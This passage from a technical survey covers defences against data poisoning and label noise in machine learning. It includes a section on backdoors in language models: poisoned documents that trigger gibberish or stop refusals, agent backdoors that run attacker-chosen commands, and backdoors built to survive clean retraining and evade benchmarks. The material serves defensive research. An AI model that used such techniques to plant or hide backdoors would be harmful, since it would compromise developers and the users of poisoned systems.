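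Another test directly compares random and worst-case perturbations. In it, the developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network, which makes the attack easier.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Random noise | 90% | 90.5% | 9 minutes |
| Adversarial training, up to 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated poisoning | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
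| Filtering by direction of greatest variation | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |

Random noise hardly helped. Ordinary adversarial training stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 14 points, while simulated poisoning gave similar protection and lowered it by about three. Filtering, which is related to the method Sever applies to gradients, did best, but this attack suits it because the poisoned pictures cluster around the target in the network's feature space. Geiping and colleagues also gave the filter the exact number of poisoned pictures to remove, which a real developer would not know.

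The same filter failed against backdoors. Geiping and colleagues put a small patch, either a noise pattern or a logo, on 5% of the training pictures and tried several kinds of patch as training perturbations.

| Training method | Success with noise trigger | Success with logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Filtering | 68.6% | 83.9% |
| Random patches of noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
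| Random patches from other pictures | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Patches optimised for the worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% |

Patches of noise protected the network much better against a noise trigger than against a logo, as expected, since an invariance-based method works less well when its designer guesses the wrong perturbation. Patches cut from other pictures, which amount to CutMix, worked against both triggers. Searching for the worst patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and achieved little. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the worst patch is hard to find, so this result counts against the available search methods more than against the minimax principle.

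### Small changes to every example

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can change every training picture slightly and keep all the labels correct. Filtering cannot help, because removing every altered example would leave no data. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that adversarial training has a guarantee against this kind of attack.

Let P be the clean distribution and P̄ the altered one, and suppose the attacker moves each input by at most r. The order-∞ Wasserstein distance between P and P̄, under which no mass may move further than the radius, is then at most r. An adversary who starts from P̄ and has the same limit could move every example back to where it came from. Therefore, for any model θ,

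E_P[ℓ(θ, x)] ≤ max over W_∞(Q, P̄) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)]

Per-example adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, which is the worst-case loss on the altered data. It therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean loss, even though the learner never sees the clean data.

An example adapted from Tao and colleagues shows the effect. Suppose that, measured in the direction of the correct label, one strong feature averages 1 and 100 weak features average 0.2 each, all with independent normal noise of variance 1. The best classifier uses all 101 features and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.4 reverses the weak ones, so they average −0.2. The best classifier for the altered data is right on only 9.0% of clean examples.

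Augmenting the altered data with equal Gaussian noise in every feature does not help, because the averages stay the same and the best classifier weighs the features as before. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.4 in effect subtracts 0.4 from the strength of every feature. Only the strong feature has any strength left, and a classifier that uses it alone is right on 84.1% of clean examples.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. With changes of up to 8/255, six attacks reduced the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 94.6% to between 9% and 61%. Training with random noise gave between 11% and 63%. Adversarial training gave between 83% and 87%, but it reached only 85.2% on an unaltered training set, about nine points below ordinary training.

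The guarantee requires the designer's radius to be at least as large as the attacker's. It is also not useful against contamination. Replacing one of the nine sound readings between −1 and 1 with a faulty 10 produces a data set 9 away from the original in order-∞ distance, and a learner trained to withstand errors of that size would learn nothing from the readings. Tao and colleagues' attackers also did not adapt to adversarial training. An attacker who expects it cannot violate the inequality, but can try to make the worst-case loss so high that the limit is useless.

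### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can succeed, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain such a proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting the training set into k parts and training a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its own content, so an attacker cannot affect where the other examples go. The models then vote on each input.

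Adding or removing one training example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leading class and give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Apart from a small correction for ties, the prediction is thus certain to survive any number of changes up to

(votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up) / 2

If 30 of 50 models vote "cat" and 11 vote "dog", the result stays the same under any nine changes to the training set. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

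Median-of-means, discussed earlier, uses the same idea for averages. The voting certificate needs no assumption about the clean distribution and applies to each input separately. But it guarantees only the prediction that the models would have made without the poison, which may be wrong.

The certificates are larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the pictures without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the training set. The table gives the number of changes that the method is guaranteed to withstand while still classifying half the test pictures correctly.

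| Data and attack | Models | Changes certified for half the test pictures | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, examples added or removed | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits, examples added or removed | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs, examples added or removed | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, examples added or removed | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, examples added or removed | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
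| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

On digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, the method tolerates changes equal to almost 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it tolerates nine changes in 50,000 pictures, or 0.018%, and accuracy falls to 70.2%. With 50 models, each learns from about 1,000 pictures and is right 56% of the time. Using more models would raise the highest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k models, but each would have less data and their predictions would agree less often.

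*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by using each example to train several models in a planned pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. If a learner needs n examples to predict well, a training set of N examples can supply only N/n separate models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

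*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors. Even if the input picture contains the trigger, the vote on it is the same as it would be without poisoned training data. This protects against the backdoor if the trigger would not fool the unpoisoned models.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Theories of contamination usually measure an attack by the share ε of the data that it corrupts, which can be misleading for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.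 Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models.

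Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger could make the model stop refusing. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that affects how the model uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000. Here too, the threshold depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but that number differs between behaviours. Anthropic describes the 250-document result as a finding about simple backdoors that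 trigger low-stakes behaviour.

At this scale, voting would leave each model with little training data. A certificate against 250 added documents requires at least 500 models. If the 260 billion tokens (word fragments) used to train the largest model were split among 500 models, each would receive about half a billion, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the study received.

### Why a low average loss does not rule out a backdoor

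Most guarantees in robust statistics concern the average loss on clean data. A backdoor can leave that average almost unchanged. Let q be the probability that a clean input contains the trigger, and suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. A model that is perfect on ordinary inputs and wrong on every input with the trigger has an average loss of q. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, the average loss is 0.000000001, and a test set of 10,000 inputs will almost certainly not reveal the backdoor.

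Conversely, if a theorem limits the average loss to δ, the average loss on inputs with the trigger can be as high as δ/q. With δ = 0.001 and q one in a billion, this limit is a million, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. A small ε does not rule out a backdoor either. At the poisoning rate used for the 13-billion-parameter model, an error of order σ√ε would be only about 0.0013σ, ignoring constants, but the backdoor still worked.

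In the example of the ten readings, a single number had to fit both the faulty reading and the sound ones, so fitting one side better meant fitting the other worse. A flexible model does not face this conflict. Suppose 10,000 pictures have correct labels, and another 100 show cats with a sticker and are labelled "dog". A model that answers "dog" whenever it sees the sticker, and otherwise classifies correctly, has zero loss on all 10,100 pictures. A model that ignored the sticker would fit them worse. No clean picture contains the sticker, so adding more clean pictures provides no evidence against the false rule. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

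CVaR and other reweighting methods give those 100 pictures extra weight until the model has learned the rule. Trimming can remove them early in training, while their losses are high, but not once the model fits them. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, reweighting that data after training cannot expose the backdoor.

Wasserstein methods can account for inputs outside the data, but only within the chosen radius. A small patch changes a few pixels completely, so it exceeds a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. Tao and colleagues also cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger.

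Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, prove a version of this argument for a model small enough to solve exactly. An attacker adds a trigger to a share π of the examples in one class and changes their labels. This lowers clean accuracy by at most order π², so a poisoning rate of 1% has an effect of at most order 0.0001. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) for a linear model, but only as π^(−1/4) if the model can also learn a curved feature aligned with the trigger. With that feature, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 needs a trigger 10 times stronger, instead of 100 times.

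Seddik and Seddik say their theory is consistent with the near-constant number of documents, but it does not predict that number, because in their model a trigger of fixed strength stops working as π approaches zero.

### Attackers who expect clean retraining

Developers usually train a language model further on carefully chosen data, and this might remove a backdoor. Changing the model's parameters can weaken the backdoor by accident, even though the clean data do not directly contradict the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic programme of later training.

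An attacker who expects a model to undergo later training can design a backdoor to survive it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost removed one ordinary backdoor from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a backdoor optimised to last survived almost intact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that carry out software tasks. After fine-tuning on clean examples and 150 steps of reinforcement learning, an ordinary backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter model still worked 44% of the time, while one designed to persist worked 81% of the time. In this test, 470 of the developer's 5,000 examples also appeared in the attacker's practice data, which may have helped the attacker.

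Those attackers had access to the model or its fine-tuning data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only add documents to the initial training text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

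An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts on the same request. By this generous measure, the success rate for the largest model after all the clean training was 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Both rates rose with model size. Before the clean training, the poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3%, so the benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

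With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the success rate for the weaker trigger fell to 1.4% in a single training run. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. But 2,500 documents had much less effect here than 250 did in the study by Souly and colleagues, whose models had a simpler behaviour to learn and received no later training.

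Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by restricting what the agent may do or asking a person to confirm risky actions. These checks do not require finding the poisoned documents or knowing the trigger.

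## Preference data with flipped labels in language-model training

The preference data that developers use to train language models contain wrong labels even without an attacker, because both human and model annotators make mistakes. A mistake swaps the preferred and rejected answers, so this is label noise with two classes. Researchers have tried both loss correction and adversarial reweighting on it.

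### From preferences to a loss

In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual starting point, each answer a to a prompt has a reward r(a), and an annotator prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In the older approach, developers fit a reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps.

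Let π(a) and π_ref(a) be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give answer a, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best model then has probabilities proportional to π_ref(a)exp(r(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the learner compares two answers. For a pair in which the annotator preferred a to b, the margin is

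m = β[log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))]

and DPO minimises the average of the logistic loss ℓ(m) = −log σ(m).

DPO allows for some disagreement between annotators. Under its Bradley-Terry model, 12% of labels should favour the worse answer when the reward gap is 2, and 0.7% when the gap is 5. Randomly flipping 10% of labels raises the second figure to 10.5%. DPO can fit that higher rate only by shrinking the gap from 5 to about 2.1, so random flips distort the clearest comparisons most.

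### How many labels are wrong

The error rate in real preference data is hard to measure because nobody observes the true preferences. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) list errors by model judges, inconsistency and differences in taste as sources of noise. They argue that collecting more data is unlikely to remove this noise.

The available figures for how many labels are wrong are indirect. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of over 80% between GPT-4 and human judges, so up to a fifth of the judgements differ, though some of those differences may be matters of taste. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and 10% worked best. This is weak evidence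 that a tenth of the labels are wrong, because 10% was the lowest rate they tried and the correction also changes how strongly each pair affects training.

### Adding or subtracting the margin

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the correction for known flip rates to DPO and call the result robust DPO (rDPO). They compare it with label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). Smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the two losses are

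cDPO: (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

rDPO: [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO and rDPO assume the same flip rate, but cDPO's smoothing penalises the margin, while rDPO's correction rewards it. Take a pair with a true reward gap of 2 and a flip rate of 10%. With unlimited data and a model that can set the margin freely, DPO learns a gap of 1.4, cDPO 1.1 and rDPO 2. Smoothing makes the bias worse because it has the same effect as randomly flipping another 10% of the labels, which brings the total flip rate to 18%. Noise augmentation worsened the bias in a similar way in the regression with noisy inputs.

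Smoothing is better suited to labels that may flip when the model is in use. If an adversary can then reverse a label with probability up to ε, the worst case adds εm to the loss on any pair with a positive margin m. cDPO is therefore a minimax method for those pairs, with the same kind of margin penalty as *TPO*.

The correction has to assume that all pairs have the same flip rate, though the order of the answers does not matter. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that if annotators make more mistakes when the better answer comes second, this is equivalent to a single average flip rate, provided the first and second answers are equally likely to be the better one.

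rDPO also gives flipped pairs the extra push towards a larger margin, so it moves faster in the wrong direction on them. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that correctly labelled pairs outnumber flipped ones, so rDPO still moves in the right direction on average. But a network that memorises individual labels can lower the corrected loss without limit, as with any backward correction.

Chowdhury and colleagues reject another option, the exact likelihood of the noisy labels, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], because its expected value differs from the clean loss. That difference does not rule the method out, because it is a forward correction, which can preserve the best solution without preserving the loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared the methods in simulations with a linear reward and 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random.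 The average relative error was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.385 for the exact likelihood.

### What the flip rate does to the error bound

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a model whose log-probabilities are linear in d parameters, the error in the parameters learned from n pairs is of order

√(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε))

where γ is the smallest slope of σ over the margins the model can produce. The factor 1 − 2ε appears because a share 1 − ε of the labels pushes the right way and a share ε pushes the wrong way, which leaves only the difference as signal. To reach the same bound as with clean labels, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

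The bound also limits how much reward the trained model loses, provided the reference model's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every parameter. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as the amount of data grows.

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 10,000 preference pairs to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO with clean labels also reached 0.99. The test favoured rDPO because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, so nearly all the noise was the kind rDPO assumes.

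### Two opposite methods with similar names

Wu and colleagues call their method Distributionally Robustifying DPO, or Dr. DPO, and describe it as optimising against the worst case. Their objective starts from the log-likelihood h = −ℓ and looks for the reweighting of the data, within a KL limit, that makes the average of h as large as possible. Maximising h means minimising the loss, so the reweighting helps the learner. The resulting training loss is

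−β′ log[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′)]

where β′ controls how strongly the method discounts badly fitting pairs. Standard KL DRO, as *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) gives it, minimises

λ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)]

Dr. DPO minimises the tilted risk with a negative tilt of −1/β′, whereas worst-case optimisation uses a positive tilt. Despite its name, it is therefore a min-min method.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the weight of a pair as proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), where σ(m) is the model's own probability for the recorded preference. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a sound pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the sound pair gets almost all the weight, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. A worst-case distribution, which is what they call these weights, would raise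 the loss.

At β′ = 1, the default, exp(−ℓ) is σ(m), so Dr. DPO maximises the model's average probability for the recorded preferences. This has the same best solution as minimising the absolute loss, which is symmetric and therefore tolerates random flips below 50% even when their rate is unknown. This symmetry explains Dr. DPO's resistance to flips better than the theory of DRO does. However, the model no longer learns how strong a preference is, because complete certainty is the best prediction for any pair whose margin it can set freely.

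The two methods in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* follow the minimax pattern. KLDPO, the KL version, weights each pair in the usual way, in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the pair's loss, so pairs that fit badly count for more. WDPO, the Wasserstein version, penalises the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the example, much like the gradient penalty that Kwon and colleagues combined with mixup. The slope of ℓ with respect to the margin m has magnitude σ(−m), which is largest for pairs that the model gets wrong. If the margins are equally sensitive to the input, a pair with a margin of −2 contributes about 55 times as much to the mean square as one with a margin of 2.

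The table adds Dr. DPO to the earlier example, where annotators reversed one pair in ten and the model favours the better answer by a margin of 2 on every pair.

| Method | Weight of a flipped pair relative to a sound one | Share of total weight on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 10% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 7.4 | 45% |

The published KLDPO experiments use far more extreme values of τ, from 0.005 to 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a flipped pair in this example would have about 500 million times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

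Later papers have often assumed that Dr. DPO is the distributionally robust method its name suggests. Kim and colleagues group it with methods that maximise the DPO loss over an ambiguity set, and Luo and colleagues say that it guards against worst-case noise and treats all comparisons alike. *TPO* lists Dr. DPO with rDPO as a defence against shifts in preferences, although both methods are designed to undo errors in the training labels.

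The difference in sign also affects what Dr. DPO can guarantee. Wu and colleagues state a theorem that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a term for sampling error, is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution. The Dr. DPO loss cannot be an upper bound for every distribution within the KL limit, because by Jensen's inequality it is never higher than the average loss on the training data, which are within that limit.

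### Experiments with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues after flipping up to 40% of the labels at random. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model favours the answer the annotator preferred. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the preferred answer in the data.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
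|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best in every column, but adding flips lowered accuracy about as much for Dr. DPO as for the other methods. Its lead over DPO was 2.6 points with no added flips and grew to only 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already in the data. The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO scored five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with the original labels. Flipping labels at random cannot add information about preferences, so the win rate must also reflect something else, such as chance or how far training moves the model.

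Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a standard preference collection, and flipped up to 30% of the labels. They tested two newer methods as well. PLC-DPO estimates from each pair's margin whether its label is sound, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Their own RW-DPO gives each label a reliability weight w, so that the probability of the recorded label is

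wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty on low weights keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's predictions clearly contradict the label. The table shows win rates against a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50% means the two models are equally good. A reward model judged the responses, and the figures are averages over three runs.

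| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The order of the first three methods agrees with the calculation above. cDPO did worse than DPO even though it had the correct flip rate, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss.

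The success of the last two methods does not show that they found the flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly, so the share that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than the flip rate. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the sound ones. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels, so some of their advantage probably comes from a general change in training, such as less overfitting. Accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly with both methods.

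Neither comparison includes KLDPO or WDPO, and the paper that introduced them did not flip labels. Its largest experiment trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on pairs containing the best and worst of ten answers, as scored by a reward model. These labels should seldom contradict the reward model, so giving extra weight to high-loss pairs carried little risk. On the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and the score on mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the score on multi-step reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36. In a smaller test, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, and KLDPO and WDPO were more robust than DPO as the test preferences shifted towards angry text. These results support the methods under distribution shift but do not show how they perform with flipped labels.

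### Mistakes that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates label flips that vary in this way and proposes FA-DPO, which learns to predict how likely each pair's label is to be flipped. As flips became more common, DPO lost accuracy quickly, cDPO and rDPO were moderately resilient, and FA-DPO did best. cDPO may have done better here because accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, and smoothing shrinks the margins but usually leaves their signs unchanged. *PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens within each answer, also tests flips whose probability depends on the reward gap between the answers.

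The reward gap between two answers limits how well any method can tell whether their label is flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true gap d is known and a label is equally likely to be sound or flipped, the best possible test still misjudges a share 1/(1 + e^|d|) of such labels. This share is 12% for a gap of 2, and 50% when the answers are equally good. Identifying every flip among n pairs from one label each requires gaps of at least about log n, which is about 10 for the 19,852 pairs in their experiment.

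### Disagreement that is not a mistake

The loss alone cannot distinguish a minority's sincere preferences from labelling mistakes, since the model fits both badly. Kim and colleagues count subjectivity as noise, whereas the KLDPO paper warns that standard preference learning favours majority views and penalises minority ones.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% sincerely prefer B. The table shows the probability of a preference for A that each method learns with unlimited data, if it can set the margin m freely. Training multiplies the odds that the model gives A instead of B by exp(m/β), shown in the last column for β = 0.1, so a modest margin has a large effect.

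The table includes Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, in which the adversary can change only the share of annotators who prefer A, within a chi-squared limit ρ. The table also includes group reweighting, which minimises the loss of the worse-off group and requires the designer to know which annotators belong to the minority.

| Method | Learned preference for A | Increase in the odds of A |
|---|---|---|
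| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | no limit |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 100% | no limit |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 75% | 59,000 times |
| DPO | 70% | 4,800 times |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 760 times |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 60% | 69 times |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 56% | 9 times |
| Group reweighting | 50% | none |

Although plain DPO learns the correct share of preferences, the trained model rarely gives the responses the minority prefers. The methods that resist flips suppress those responses further. In rDPO, the assumed flip rate ε sets how much of the disagreement is treated as error, and at ε = 0.3 all of it is. RW-DPO can suppress them even more, because a label with a weight of 0 trains the model towards the opposite of the annotator's choice. In their language-model runs, Luo and colleagues used settings that reduced the weight of suspect labels without reversing them.

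If the 30% were mistakes and everyone really preferred A, the split would still be 70:30, but the right answer would be 100%, and the methods at the bottom of the table would be furthest from it.

Additional information can help separate sincere preferences from labelling errors. An annotator who sees the same pair again will probably repeat a sincere preference but not a random slip. Several labels per pair also provide the share of votes that DPO-PRO needs. With only one label per pair, that share is 0 or 1, the adversary cannot change it, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. But repeated labels cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes consistently. A group label protects a minority only if the designer has recognised the group.
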